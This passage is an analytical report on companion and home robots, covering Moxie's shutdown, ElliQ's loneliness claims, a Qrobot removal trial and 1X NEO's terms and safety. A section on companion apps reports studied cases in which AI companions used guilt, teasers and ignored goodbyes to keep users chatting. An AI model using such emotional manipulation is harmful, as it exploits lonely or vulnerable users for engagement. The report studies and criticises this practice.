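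That is a better record than the term "snake oil", often used in discussions of AI products, would suggest. But the researchers were deliberately generous, spent no more than a few minutes on each claim and left out sweeping promises they couldn't test. They also had to drop every claim about Vector because theirs didn't work at all. Vector's original maker, Anki, had shut down abruptly in 2019, and another company was selling a later version. Of the 168 customer reviews the team read, 18 were from Vector owners who couldn't use their robot, and these made up more than 60% of the Vector reviews. The manufacturer's page listed Vector as "sold out" without mentioning the problem.

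So the 98% success rate excludes the robot that failed most completely. It also reflects only how the robots worked when they were tested. The team began testing in spring 2024, and by December Embodied was warning that Moxie would stop working, so even confirmed claims about its features that were true when a parent read them could be worthless by Christmas.

It's less clear that Embodied oversold Moxie as a friend. Yang and colleagues criticise the marketing of children's robots for promising constant companionship and playing down the word "robot". Yet Gunawan and colleagues found only one claim in Moxie's materials that described it as a person, compared with 12 for Miko, 18 for Vector and 19 for Eilik. Between April and July 2024, though, Embodied changed the product's name from "Moxie Robot" to "Moxie AI Companion". Children could also bond with the robot however Embodied marketed it,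 mainly because of its voice and face.

Embodied disclosed that Moxie needed Wi-Fi. A parent could have worked out from this that the robot depended on remote servers, but not how long the company could afford to run them.

### How long will it be supported?

Few makers of connected products tell shoppers on the product page how long software support will last. For the FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), agency staff examined 184 products in 64 categories, from toasters to hearing aids. They spent up to three minutes on each product's page looking for this information and did not find it for 163 products, or 88.6%.

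They then searched Google for up to three minutes and found no answer for 124 of the products. For 30 products, the information was on the maker's website but not on the product's page. Two product pages listed "lifetime" support, but another page from the same maker gave an end date of 2028 for one, and security updates for the other had stopped in 2021.

The staff didn't open linked manuals, warranties or terms of use, so some makers may have disclosed a date in them. The sample came largely from lists of recommended products, and it included robot vacuums, mops and lawnmowers but no companion robots. The review measured whether makers disclosed a date, not how long they supported their products. A maker that states no date may support its product for a decade, and Embodied could have stated a date and still closed.

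Hiding the date may be illegal in some cases. The FTC staff argued that silence about updates could breach the rules on written warranties, or count as deceptive if the maker had implied that the product would last. Cutting off support could also be unfair if it causes substantial harm that buyers can't reasonably avoid. The agency has sometimes let companies off when they gave refunds. Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* describes cases in which the FTC took no action over music and old baseball games that customers could no longer access, partly because the sellers had refunded them. The agency also closed an inquiry in 2016 into Nest Labs, which had cut off a $300 smart-home hub. This kind of pressure works on a company that has money, but Embodied said it had none.

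### Binding a maker in advance

A start-up is unlikely to prepare voluntarily for its own closure. Embodied's chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, wrote that the company had "every reason to believe" its funding round would succeed, according to Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'*. Founders who believe that will spend their remaining money on the product, so any protection has to be in place while they are still optimistic.

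The cheapest remedy is a stated support period, such as three years from purchase. Parents could then compare robots before their child meets one, which matters because later warnings may do little. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) argues that people may be unable to resist bonding with a social robot even when they fully understand what it is, much as they grow fond of characters in films. With a stated period, parents need only decide whether three years is worth $799, whatever they believe about the robot's feelings. The period would also bind a solvent company that lost interest in its product. If the company went bankrupt, the owner would have a legal claim but would probably recover little money.

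Yang and colleagues suggest that regulators could prepare for a maker's closure by requiring insurance, money in escrow (held by a third party, out of the maker's reach) or a documented transition plan before a robot goes on sale. They also favour robots that keep some functions without the maker's servers, as do Gunawan and colleagues.

Ways of protecting owners if a maker closes differ widely in cost. Suppose a maker sells an $800 robot with three years of promised service, and owes owners a refund for the unused part if it closes early. To guarantee that refund from the first day, it would have to put the whole $800 in escrow and release it gradually, which leaves nothing to pay for parts. Insurance would be cheaper. With a one-in-five chance that the maker closes halfway through, when the refund is $400, the average payout is $80 per robot. Keeping six months of server costs in reserve,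 at $5 a month, takes $30 per robot. Writing a version of the software that runs locally might take six months of an engineer's time, or $90,000 in total.

| Remedy | Per robot, if 10,000 sell | Per robot, if 1,000 sell |
|---|---|---|
| Full price in escrow at first | $800 | $800 |
| Insurance, before the insurer's own costs | $80 | $80 |
| Six months of server costs in reserve | $30 | $30 |
| Local software, ready at launch | $9 | $90 |

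The reserve looks like the best option for its cost. It would extend the warning from a few days to half a year, giving parents time to prepare a child and volunteers time to work on the software, though it wouldn't save the robot. The reserve would need to be legally separate from the company's other money, or creditors could claim it.

Local software can last longer if somebody can install it. One reviewer in the study by Gunawan and colleagues got a dead Vector working again with third-party open-source software, but most families can't do that. A maker could make this easier by building the local version into the robot and testing it before launch. Even then, nobody would be obliged to fix security holes in a device with a camera in a child's bedroom, so software released at closure should probably include a simple way to turn off the camera and the internet connection.

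### Would small firms still try?

Some of the survey participants thought a duty to continue made no sense. "Who is funding the operation of this network?" one asked. A reserve or insurance policy could fund it, but somebody has to pay for that beforehand, and companion robots have been a terrible business. IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri* reported that three of the most viable makers of social home robots had failed in less than a year.

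In the invented example, insurance, a reserve and local software add $119 to the cost of an $800 robot if the maker sells 10,000. A company that sells only 1,000, and that insurers think has an even chance of closing halfway through, would pay $320 per robot. Few start-ups could absorb that, and Jibo was already struggling to compete with a much cheaper speaker. A rule requiring all three could leave the market to companies the size of Amazon. Children might lose something too. Longreads (2026), summarising a magazine feature, says research suggests that these robots can help children practise social skills, though the feature also questions whether the approach works.

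The high premium is a burden, but it reflects a risk that buyers already bear without knowing its size. If a robot has an even chance of going dead in 18 months, parents who pay $799 are getting a worse deal than they think, and the maker is competing partly by leaving the cost of that risk out of the price.

Some families might pay for more security. After the announcement, parents offered Embodied much higher subscription fees to keep Moxie running. But they made those offers when their children were about to lose a friend, and they might have refused the same fee when buying the robot. The offers also show how much a less scrupulous company could charge attached families by threatening to close.

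A rule could be lighter for small firms without exempting them. Yang and colleagues recommend basing obligations on the type of technology and how vulnerable its users are. Under that approach, a company that sells a desk toy for adults might only have to state a support period, while one that sells a talking companion robot for autistic six-year-olds would also have to hold a reserve. At $30 a robot, the reserve would have added less than 4% to Moxie's final price.

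## ElliQ and Qrobot: does frequent use show that a robot helps?

A support period protects a family's money, but it doesn't show that the robot helps anyone. Makers of companion robots often cite frequent use as evidence that their robots help. Intuition Robotics, an Israeli company, has usage figures among the most impressive. It makes ElliQ, a robot that New York State's Office for the Aging gives to older residents.

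ElliQ looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head, next to a touch screen. It can't leave the table, so the harms to worry about are psychological, such as dependence on the robot or less contact with people. Unlike an Echo, which mostly waits for a command, ElliQ may light up and speak when its owner enters the room, suggest some stretching or give a reminder about medicine. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower who has had one for about four years and plays bingo through it with hundreds of other people. "It's like you have somebody living with you," Niemiec said, though he sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while. People who don't get the robot through a public programme pay $250 to start and at least $40 a month.

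### Thirty-seven times a day

The New York programme began in 2022. A year later, the state reported that participants used ElliQ over 30 times a day, six days a week, for 23 minutes a day, according to The Altamont Enterprise's *State lauds use of ‘empathetic’ robots in care of elderly*. *NYSOFA combats aging adult loneliness with ElliQ robot* (Wessling, 2023) attributed the 30 interactions only to "some users", which is a much weaker claim than an average.

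Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026) gives a higher count, which it attributes to the state office, of about 37 interactions a day, taking roughly 23 minutes. Hoodline is a local news site that uses AI to help write its articles, and the 23-minute figure is unchanged from 2023, so the article may have combined a new count with an old duration.

Taken at face value, 23 minutes divided by 37 interactions is about 37 seconds each, long enough to ask about the weather. None of these accounts defines an interaction, so a ten-minute chat might count as one or as twenty. A robot that starts conversations can also raise the count by speaking more often, if its owner answers.

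The state also reported that more than 75% of interactions were related to improving users' social, physical or mental well-being. That figure probably includes small talk and jokes, because LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, put companionship at 50% of use and health and wellness at 24%. Small talk and jokes may well improve users' well-being, but counting them in this category doesn't show that they do.

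In *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, an article with co-authors from ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024) write that one can classify "trust" by the "frequency, variety, consistency and conversational depth" of a person's interactions. By that standard, someone who talks to ElliQ all day because nobody else calls would be classified as trusting it a great deal. The company also used usage patterns and interviews from about 200 early testers to set how often the robot starts a conversation. Its algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell whether the software is now designed to increase conversation or to do something else.

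### Ninety-five per cent of what?

The best-known claim about ElliQ comes from a press release by the New York State Office for the Aging (NYSOFA) and Intuition Robotics, *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness* (2023). NYSOFA's director, Greg Olsen, told the public radio station WAMC (2023) that the programme had reduced loneliness by 95%. But Fortune (2023) reported his claim as 95% of users reporting a reduction. On Intuition Robotics' blog, Andruszkiewicz (2023) similarly wrote in *The Results Are In* that ElliQ had reduced loneliness "for 95.9% of respondents" in a wider survey.

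Reducing loneliness in 95% of users is very different from reducing loneliness by 95%. The UCLA loneliness scale, a standard questionnaire, gives scores from 20 (least lonely) to 80. Suppose 100 people each score 50, and after a month with a robot 95 of them score 48 while the other five haven't changed. Then 95% of users have become less lonely, but the average has fallen only from 50 to 48.1. A 95% reduction in loneliness would take the average to 21.5, almost the lowest possible.

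The ElliQ survey couldn't have measured a reduction of that kind anyway. After someone had lived with the robot for at least 30 days, ElliQ itself gave them a short questionnaire, the CoBot-I-7, which asked whether they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. The researchers reported no loneliness score from before the robot arrived and no comparison with similar people who didn't have the robot.

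In the survey that Broadbent and colleagues describe, 173 of 278 users answered, and 80% of those 173 agreed or strongly agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot. Andruszkiewicz's 95.9% probably comes from the same survey, since both totals match. The blog doesn't show the calculation, but the figure may include milder answers. On a separate question, 74% said their quality of life was better or very much better, or 90% if those who chose "somewhat better" are included. New York's 95% comes from 107 people, some of whom were also among the 173.

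People who answered the wider survey had used the robot on more days than those who didn't. This may be because people who like ElliQ both use it more and answer its questions. Having ElliQ ask the questions could also make the results look better than they are. When one user in a company video thanked ElliQ for being a friend, it replied, "Thank you for being my friend too." Users might feel rude telling a robot that talks this way that it hasn't helped.

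Even if none of the 105 people who didn't answer the survey felt less lonely, 138 out of 278, or about half, still did. The state also screens residents to find those who suit the robot, and Broadbent and colleagues found that it works best for people who live alone and don't consider themselves socially active. ElliQ quite plausibly comforts many of the people who get it. But their answers don't show how much less lonely they are than they would have been without it, or whether the heaviest users benefit most.

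The company's earlier evidence was more limited. The *2022 ElliQ Impact Report* (Skuler, 2022) described a survey of 40 users who had opted in, most of whom agreed that the robot increased companionship.

### Trials with a comparison group

Broadbent and colleagues call for randomised controlled trials comparing ElliQ with other remedies for loneliness. MedPath's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, a copy of a trial registry entry, lists a randomised controlled trial of ElliQ as completed. Baycrest, a care and research centre in Toronto, sponsored the trial, which had 54 participants. Half were to get ElliQ for eight weeks while the others waited their turn, and everyone was to fill in the UCLA scale. Unfortunately, the results don't seem to have been published. They would be better evidence of whether ElliQ reduces loneliness than usage figures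 are.

A Japanese trial of another robot did report its results. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, recruited lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in and around Tokyo, and randomly assigned about half to receive BOCCO emo, a small talking robot, for four weeks. Among the 68 people who finished, loneliness on the UCLA scale fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 without it. The true effect could be tiny, because the 95% confidence interval for the 3.1-point difference runs from 0.4 to 5.9. The researchers had planned the trial around a difference of 7 points, which they considered meaningful.

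Participants exchanged a median of 4.1 messages a day with BOCCO emo, about an eighth of the 30 or more interactions reported for ElliQ. A robot can apparently make people somewhat less lonely without talking to them so often. The comparison is rough, though. The two companies may count interactions differently, and trained human operators wrote BOCCO emo's replies, so the trial partly measured the effect of having a kind person available at any hour.

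Results for other robots are mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults in which loneliness, isolation and depression improved more among those with a care robot. It also describes a study that sorted users of Hyodol, another care robot, into three groups by how they engaged with it. Loneliness fell in some groups, but not by a statistically significant amount.

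### Taking the robot away

The most direct test of whether use and benefit go together involved children. Qrobot is a desktop robot shaped like the penguin mascot of the Chinese messaging service QQ. It talks, tells stories, runs quizzes and shows pictures of faces for children to label with feelings. Many researchers hope that autistic children can practise skills with such robots, as patient and predictable partners, and then use them with people.

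Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, tested this with 40 autistic children aged five to nine who had already used Qrobot for up to three months. They randomly assigned half the families to keep the robot and half to store it out of the child's sight and reach for eight weeks. Guardians filled in questionnaires about the child's social motivation, empathy and anxiety at the start, after four weeks and at the end. The children answered questions about their own anxiety and mood, and took a test of judging people's feelings from pictures of their eyes. The study ended with usable data for 19 children who kept the robot and 18 whose robot was stored.

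| Measure | Who answered | Kept the robot, start to end | Lost the robot, start to end | Effect size at the end (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social motivation | Guardian | 35.1 to 30.2 | 32.8 to 41.2 | 1.75 in favour of removal (0.99 to 2.51) |
| Reading feelings from eyes | Child | 13.8 to 13.3 | 13.8 to 16.6 | 1.08 in favour of removal (0.39 to 1.77) |
| Empathy | Guardian | 37.4 to 34.9 | 34.8 to 40.6 | 0.90 in favour of removal (0.22 to 1.57) |
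| Anxiety (lower is better) | Guardian | 37.8 to 32.6 | 40.4 to 40.2 | 0.92 in favour of keeping (0.24 to 1.59) |
| Anxiety and depression (lower is better) | Child | 64.0 to 40.2 | 69.2 to 68.8 | 2.30 in favour of keeping (1.47 to 3.13) |

The effect size, Cohen's d, is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. For social motivation, the gap is 11 points and the spread is about 6.3, so d is 1.75. Researchers usually call an effect above 0.8 large. All five effects are above that threshold, and three of them favour taking the robot away.

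Children who kept Qrobot were calmer, and one guardian said that tantrums that used to last over half an hour now ended in about twenty minutes. But these children's social motivation fell. One boy could answer the robot's questions about emotions but seemed confused or indifferent when his little sister cried. By contrast, a girl who no longer had the robot covered her mother with a blanket and said, "Mommy, rest."

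Qrobot did very well on ordinary product measures. Sixteen of the 19 families that kept it reported daily or near-daily use, and the children gave it an average of 98 out of 100 for ease of use, though a score that high from children this young may partly reflect a tendency to agree with whatever an adult reads out. A manager who saw only those numbers would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

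### How much weight can the trial bear?

The guardians knew whether their child still had the robot, and those who had put it away may have been watching for signs of improvement, which could inflate the scores for social motivation and empathy. This is less of a problem for the eyes test, because the children took it themselves and the researchers scored it. The children without the robot did better on that test too, but it measures how well they recognise feelings in pictures, not whether they make friends.

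Parents also filled the time that the robot had taken up. Of the 18 families that lost it, 11 described more shared activities, such as reading or playing outdoors, while nine described more television or tablet time. The benefit may have come from the reading. This hardly matters to a parent deciding whether to put the robot away, as long as removing it does lead to more time together. It matters more to a designer, who might get the same benefit by building activities that need a parent to join in.

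Qrobot doesn't keep usage logs, so the researchers had only guardians' reports of how much each child used it. They couldn't check whether the heaviest users lost the most social motivation. The trial compares having the robot with not having it, rather than more use with less.

The children who lost the robot had also been diagnosed for longer, by nearly six months on average, and may have been readier to turn to people. Adjusting for this made little difference to the results. The trial was small, lasted only eight weeks, and included only families who already owned the robot, so it can't show what happens to first-time users or over several years.

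The self-reported anxiety and depression of the children who kept Qrobot fell by more than a third in eight weeks, and their social motivation dropped by five points, even though they had the robot before the trial and went on using it as usual. The robot's effects might build up slowly, but the guardians' expectations or being in a study could also have changed these scores. About a third of the final gap in the guardians' anxiety ratings was already there at the start.

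The researchers have also published conflicting numbers. *Beyond Usability* (Meng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes what is evidently the same trial, with some of the same quotations and identical scores for the children who kept the robot. But it counts 21 children who lost the robot instead of 18, and gives their final social motivation score as 37.2 instead of 41.2. That would reduce the effect size from 1.75 to about 1.3. The effect is in the same direction in both versions, but the exact figures in the table shouldn't be relied on until someone explains the difference.

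The trial is decent evidence that a child can love a robot, use it every day and become calmer without getting better at dealing with people, but much weaker evidence that robots like Qrobot make autistic children less sociable.

### A test that any maker could run

Meng and colleagues propose removal as a general test for products that encourage habits, and call it the Withdrawal Test. A maker would first choose an outcome that matters outside the product, such as loneliness or how often a child approaches other children. It would measure this in users who had agreed to take part, then randomly choose half of them to go without the robot for a few weeks. At the end, it would measure everyone again and return the robots. In the Baycrest trial of ElliQ, the people who got the robot first similarly had to give it back and complete the loneliness scale again nine weeks later.

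The maker of a connected robot could switch off casual conversation through software, without collecting any hardware, and leave medicine reminders running. This would be safer than removing everything and would also show which function was helping.

The number of people needed depends on how small an effect the maker wants to detect. A common rule of thumb is

people in each group = 16 × (spread of scores ÷ smallest difference worth detecting)²

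which gives an 80% chance of finding a difference of that size if it exists. Murayama and Takase assumed a spread of 10 points on the UCLA scale. Detecting a difference of 7 points then takes about 33 people in each group, close to the 36 that they aimed for after allowing for dropouts. Detecting the 3 points that they actually found would take about 180. The Baycrest trial, with 27 in each group, would probably have missed any difference much smaller than 8 points.

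New York acquired about 900 ElliQs, enough for a trial with 360 users. Waiving a $40 monthly fee for 180 people for two months would cost the company about $14,000, plus the expense of running the study. That is little compared with the $1.4 million the state's programme cost over two years, according to WAMC. Unlike a single family, a public agency buying hundreds of robots is also in a position to ask for such a trial.

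A company that pays its managers based on daily use has little reason to run this test voluntarily. The test deliberately lowers use among half of the participants, and the result could embarrass the company or persuade some families that they can do without the robot. A maker that sells working hours under an uptime guarantee would have little reason to run it either, because the maker would learn nothing about breakdowns.

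The result can also be ambiguous. If people do worse after the robot is removed, it may have been helping them, or it may have made them dependent. People hear worse without their hearing aids, but that doesn't show that hearing aids are harmful. An 88-year-old who misses a talking robot may simply have lost some pleasant company. Other results are easier to interpret. If people do better without the robot, it was probably getting in the way of something, and if children keep their new skills after it is gone, its temporary support worked. The test is therefore most informative for robots such as Moxie, whose makers promise to teach a skill that should outlast the product.

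Removing a robot can also hurt. The guardians of children who lost Qrobot described some disappointment, which lasted about a week for one boy, but no lasting distress. However, these children had known the robot for a few months at most, and their families could have it back after the study, which wouldn't be possible if the robot had stopped working because its maker closed.

### Software that won't let people leave

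None of these studies shows a maker deliberately sacrificing its users' interests to increase use. The clearest evidence that this can happen comes from companion apps, which let people talk to an artificial friend or partner on their phones. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In roughly four cases out of ten, the app responded with emotional pressure. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something interesting that the user would miss, and others ignored the goodbye.

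The researchers then ran experiments in which American adults chatted with a companion, said goodbye and received either a plain farewell or a manipulative one. The most effective tactics increased activity after the goodbye by as much as 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. A usage dashboard would show the extra activity but not whether the user was angry or happy.

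These tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit the app, at least when the manipulation was obvious. A company might avoid them if it tracked retention over several months, but adopt them if it tracked minutes per session. One of the six apps, which focuses on well-being, used none of these tactics, so a companion doesn't have to work this way. The audit can't show whether companies intended the manipulation, because a language model could pick up clingy farewells from fiction or users' ratings without anyone asking for them. However, a company that watches session length has little reason to remove them.

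The findings may not carry over to robots. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to physical robots and to characters on a screen. Robots were more persuasive than computers in some studies, and patients followed a robot's instructions more readily than a tablet's. Children felt more empathy for a robot than for an on-screen version of it. Results on trust are mixed, and some studies found no difference between a robot and a virtual character or smart speaker. If a guilt-inducing farewell works on a phone, it has a fair chance of working at least as well from a robot whose face turns to watch its owner leave, but that is a guess until someone tests it with a robot.

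Robots also differ from apps in how a conversation ends. Once a user closes a companion app, it can only send notifications. ElliQ's owner can walk away, but the robot may start talking again when the owner comes back into the room. But relatives or a case manager may notice if a robot on the kitchen table becomes a nuisance, whereas nobody else sees a private chat on a phone. A flat monthly fee also gives Intuition Robotics more reason to keep customers than to lengthen each conversation. The published accounts give no sign that ElliQ makes people feel guilty for leaving.

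There is evidence that ElliQ sometimes talks too much. Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge that some users were surprised or annoyed by its habit of starting conversations. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which older people found such robots intrusive or patronising.

### A warning needs a listener

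There is a serious safety argument for engagement, especially for robots that look after people. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, part of the University of York's guidance on the safety of autonomous systems, Menon discusses robots that help older people live independently. These robots encourage people to do things for themselves. If someone leaves the oven on, the robot warns them, but they have to turn it off. The robot therefore can't protect an owner who ignores it or has switched it off.

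As an invented example, suppose a robot's owner leaves the oven on 20 times a year, the robot notices 95% of the time, and the owner acts on 90% of its warnings. The warnings then resolve about 17 of the 20 incidents. If constant chatter has irritated the owner so much that they act on only half of the warnings, that number falls to 9.5, and even a perfect sensor would raise it only to 10. The maker would still have met an uptime guarantee in every case, because the robot was working when it gave the warning.

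People keep listening to a robot that has what Menon calls "social credibility", which is how well it respects the norms of the home, such as not interrupting too often or coming too close. Companionship can help, because people are more willing to switch off a robot they see as a mere device. A maker that wants people to heed oven warnings therefore has a good reason to make its robot pleasant, and perhaps even to let it tell jokes.

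ElliQ also depends on its owner's cooperation. According to Hoodline, when something seems wrong, it prompts its owner to contact a carer or someone else they trust, rather than calling the emergency services itself. That prompt may not help much if the owner has got used to ignoring the robot.

But this is an argument for making sure that owners listen to the robot when it matters, and more daily interactions can make that less likely. When a robot's credibility is low, Menon recommends that it drop or delay minor prompts, such as offers of food and drink, so that its owner will still respond to a critical one. A robot that followed this advice would sometimes say less, so its interaction count would fall. A manager with a usage target might well respond by restoring the minor prompts.

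Use that serves some purpose of the owner's differs from use that the maker pursues for its own sake, and the maker can tell them apart only by measuring something besides use.

| What the robot is for | Easy to count | Closer to the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine reminders | Reminders given | Doses taken on time |
| Warnings about the home | Warnings given | Warnings acted on |
| Teaching social skills | Sessions a week | How the child behaves with other people |
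| Contact with family | Video calls made | All contact, with or without the robot |
| Company | Conversations a day | Loneliness, with someone other than the robot asking |

The measures on the right all cost more to collect, and some would require the maker to know more about a household than the people in it might like. ElliQ already has a camera and a microphone, and its terms let the company share usage data with partners. A maker could limit the intrusion by asking a sample of volunteers instead of monitoring everyone.

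Companionship is the hardest case, because talking to the robot is a large part of what the owner wants. If Niemiec enjoys being greeted in the morning, the greeting is useful even if it leads to nothing else. Even so, there is no reason to think that 37 conversations a day are better for him than 20. For a child learning to deal with people, success might mean no longer using the robot, which the maker would count as a lost customer in its retention figures.

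## 1X NEO and the first home humanoids: what buyers are promised

NEO is a humanoid robot that its maker, 1X, sells as household help. It is 5 feet 6 inches tall and weighs 66 pounds (30 kg). Unlike ElliQ, it can walk across a room, pick things up and fall over, so it can hurt people physically as well as emotionally. 1X started in Norway in 2014 as Halodi Robotics and now has its headquarters in California. It opened pre-orders for NEO on 28 October 2025. In its launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the company set the price at $20,000 for early buyers. Subscribers will pay $499 a month, but their robots will ship later.

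1X said that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. If it doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can book a session with a "1X Expert", who sees through the robot's cameras and guides it remotely. eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* reported that the first robots will rely on this remote control, called teleoperation, for part of their work. Owners can declare rooms off limits, and the robot can blur people's faces, according to The Robot Report.

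At these prices, 40 months of subscription cost about as much as buying the robot. Sacra's *1X Teleoperated Home Robot Service*, a piece of investor research, puts the minimum subscription at six months, or about $3,000. After that a disappointed subscriber can cancel, whereas a buyer has paid in full before 1X accepts the order. If 1X closed as Embodied did, a buyer could also lose far more than the $799 that Moxie cost.

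### Where the deliveries stand

According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), the company took orders for 10,000 robots, a year's production, in five days. These orders are refundable deposits of $200, so they brought in about $2 million, rather than the $200 million that full payment would have. In April 2026 the company told customers that some would get their robots that year and others later. The robots it was then making in Hayward, California, were going mainly to its own staff to test at home.

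In May, heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gave a year-end target for the first private deliveries. On 3 November, Koetsier's (2026) *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* still called NEO "upcoming". By early December, there seemed to be no clear public sign that a paying household had received one.

That is well behind an earlier plan for thousands of robots in 2025 and tens of thousands in 2026 (Segal, 2025, *1X*). The delay may be good for safety. Testing on staff protects customers, although employees, unlike a visiting grandparent, know the robot's quirks.

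Other makers are further from selling to families. Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026) reports that Tesla now expects to deliver its Optimus robot to customers in late 2027 and blames the delay on problems with hands, durability and AI. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), Brett Adcock, who runs the Californian company Figure, says it will sell to consumers only once it has proven safety and reliability, and will probably lease its robots. In Sifted's *1x humanoid robot launch*, investors and founders said that technology safe enough for messy homes was still years away. For now, NEO buyers have to rely on the specifications and the contract because there is no record of other families' experience.

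### What a $200 deposit buys

Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), the $200 deposit buys a place on a waiting list. When a robot becomes available, 1X sends an invitation to buy or subscribe, and the customer has fourteen days to cancel and get the deposit back. 1X can also cancel for any reason if it refunds the deposit. It promises no delivery date and can change the price until it accepts the order.

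Two of the clauses look alarming. Under one, all specifications and performance data are "no more than a general illustration" of the product and not a warranty. The other limits 1X's total liability, even for negligence, as far as the law allows, to the amount of the deposit, which is 1% of the robot's price.

But these clauses are in a contract for a place in a queue. A customer who is still waiting has no robot that could injure anyone, so the most likely disputes are about the deposit or a late delivery. The cap would matter much more if 1X repeated it in the contract for the robot itself. Product liability law would then determine whether the cap held after an injury.

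The contract for the robot is a separate document, the Terms of Sale, which 1X will present at purchase. Warranty details will be in that document or in the invitation. 1X doesn't appear to have published the Terms of Sale or any subscription terms, so families have no public promise on uptime, repair times or compensation for injuries. The terms may turn out to be generous, but a guarantee can persuade buyers that a new machine is reliable only if they can read it. Vecna, by contrast, announced its guarantee for self-driving forklifts publicly.

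A family could also lose its deposit without having seen the warranty if the warranty first appears on the payment page and the family takes more than two weeks after the invitation to decide. If the warranty comes with the invitation, the family has those two weeks to study it.

### Five days without a robot

Suppose a subscriber's NEO breaks down on a Monday and works again on Saturday. Five days is a sixth of a 30-day month, so a proportional refund would be

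$499 × 5 ÷ 30 = $83.

The pre-order terms provide no such refund because they don't govern the subscription. Uptime for the month is 83.3%, which would earn a business customer a large credit under the kinds of SLA described earlier.

| Terms applied to a $499 subscription | Credit for five lost days |
|---|---|
| 1X's pre-order terms | None |
| Refund in proportion to the days lost | $83 |
| Google Workspace's scale (fifteen days' credit below 95%) | $250 |
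| The invented warehouse contract (5% for each full point below 98%) | $349 |

If 10,000 subscribers each lost five days a year, proportional refunds would cost 1X about $830,000. That would pay for several reliability engineers, so even this modest promise could affect how the company spends its money.

1X's product page, *NEO*, rates the tendon drive, the motors and cords that move the joints, at 2 million cycles under normal load and 100,000 under three times that load. The words "1 day service replacement" follow each number and are the nearest thing to a public promise about repairs. They could mean that 1X will replace a worn drive within a day of a call, or that the work takes a day once a technician arrives.

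Two million cycles is less than it sounds. A joint that moves once every five seconds for four hours a day, which is one full battery charge, completes 2,880 cycles a day and reaches 2 million in just under two years. Heavy lifting shortens its life. Engineers often assume that each movement uses up a fixed share of a part's life. On that assumption, if one movement in twenty is at triple load, the drive lasts

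1 ÷ (0.95 ÷ 2,000,000 + 0.05 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 1.03 million cycles,

or about a year. NEO can move in 75 separate ways, from bending a finger to turning its neck, and most of these joints will work less hard than the one in the example. But if the robot needed ten one-day repairs a year, its uptime would be 97.3%, just short of the 98% in the warehouse example.

1X invests in durability even though it has no known SLA. It says its reliability lab has run more than 20 million test cycles, and that it conditions the tendon joints before final assembly to weed out early failures. It has ordinary commercial reasons to do this, because a robot that broke down in its first month would be expensive to fix and bad publicity for a company with thousands of people on its waiting list.

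### What a 30-kilogram robot can do to a person

NEO's designers clearly considered collisions. A soft polymer lattice surrounds the body, and covers keep fingers out of the joints. The tendon drives have low inertia, which reduces the force of a blow, and someone can push the limbs back by hand. In the multitask model, this safety work earns an indirect return because a nervous buyer can see and feel the softness.

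The product page gives one injury figure, a head injury criterion (HIC) below 250. Crash testers use the HIC to estimate how dangerous a blow is from how sharply it accelerates the head. For a steady acceleration it is

HIC = t × a^2.5

where t is the duration in seconds and a is the acceleration as a multiple of gravity. If the blow lasts 15 milliseconds, a score of 250 means about 49 times gravity. American car-crash rules allow a score of 700 for a dummy of an average man and 390 for one of a one-year-old, so NEO's figure is well within both.

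It is hard to know how reassuring this is because 1X doesn't specify the collision. The page lists a top hand speed of 8 metres per second and a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, and a blow from a fast hand is very different from a bump at walking pace. The HIC also doesn't cover crushed fingers, scalds or falls from tripping over the robot.

A fall could do more harm than a bump. At walking speed, a 30 kg robot carries about 29 joules of energy. If it topples and its centre of mass drops 80 cm, the fall releases about 235 joules, eight times as much. The floor would absorb some of that energy and the padding would spread the rest, but the robot could still land on a toddler. 1X lists a top running speed of 6.2 metres per second, at which NEO would carry about 575 joules, though household chores seem unlikely to require that speed.

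Covered joints don't stop a hand from crushing what it holds. Suppose NEO grips an object from both sides with rubbery fingers whose friction coefficient is 0.5. To hold 18 pounds, the most one arm can carry, it has to press with about 80 newtons on each side. A 200-gram glass needs only 2 newtons. The software has to choose the right force within this fortyfold range, whether the hand is holding a full pot or a child's wrist. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, noted that NEO's hands have touch sensors and force control but that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

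NEO's battery stores 842 watt-hours, about as much as fourteen laptops, and the robot plugs itself in to charge, possibly while everyone is asleep. 1X says the robot's electronics check the pack 100 times a second. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) points out that battery risk in robots also depends on how the pack fits into a machine that moves and interacts with people. For example, a humanoid might damage its battery by falling down the stairs, then walk to its charger and plug itself in.

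### Stopping a machine that has to balance

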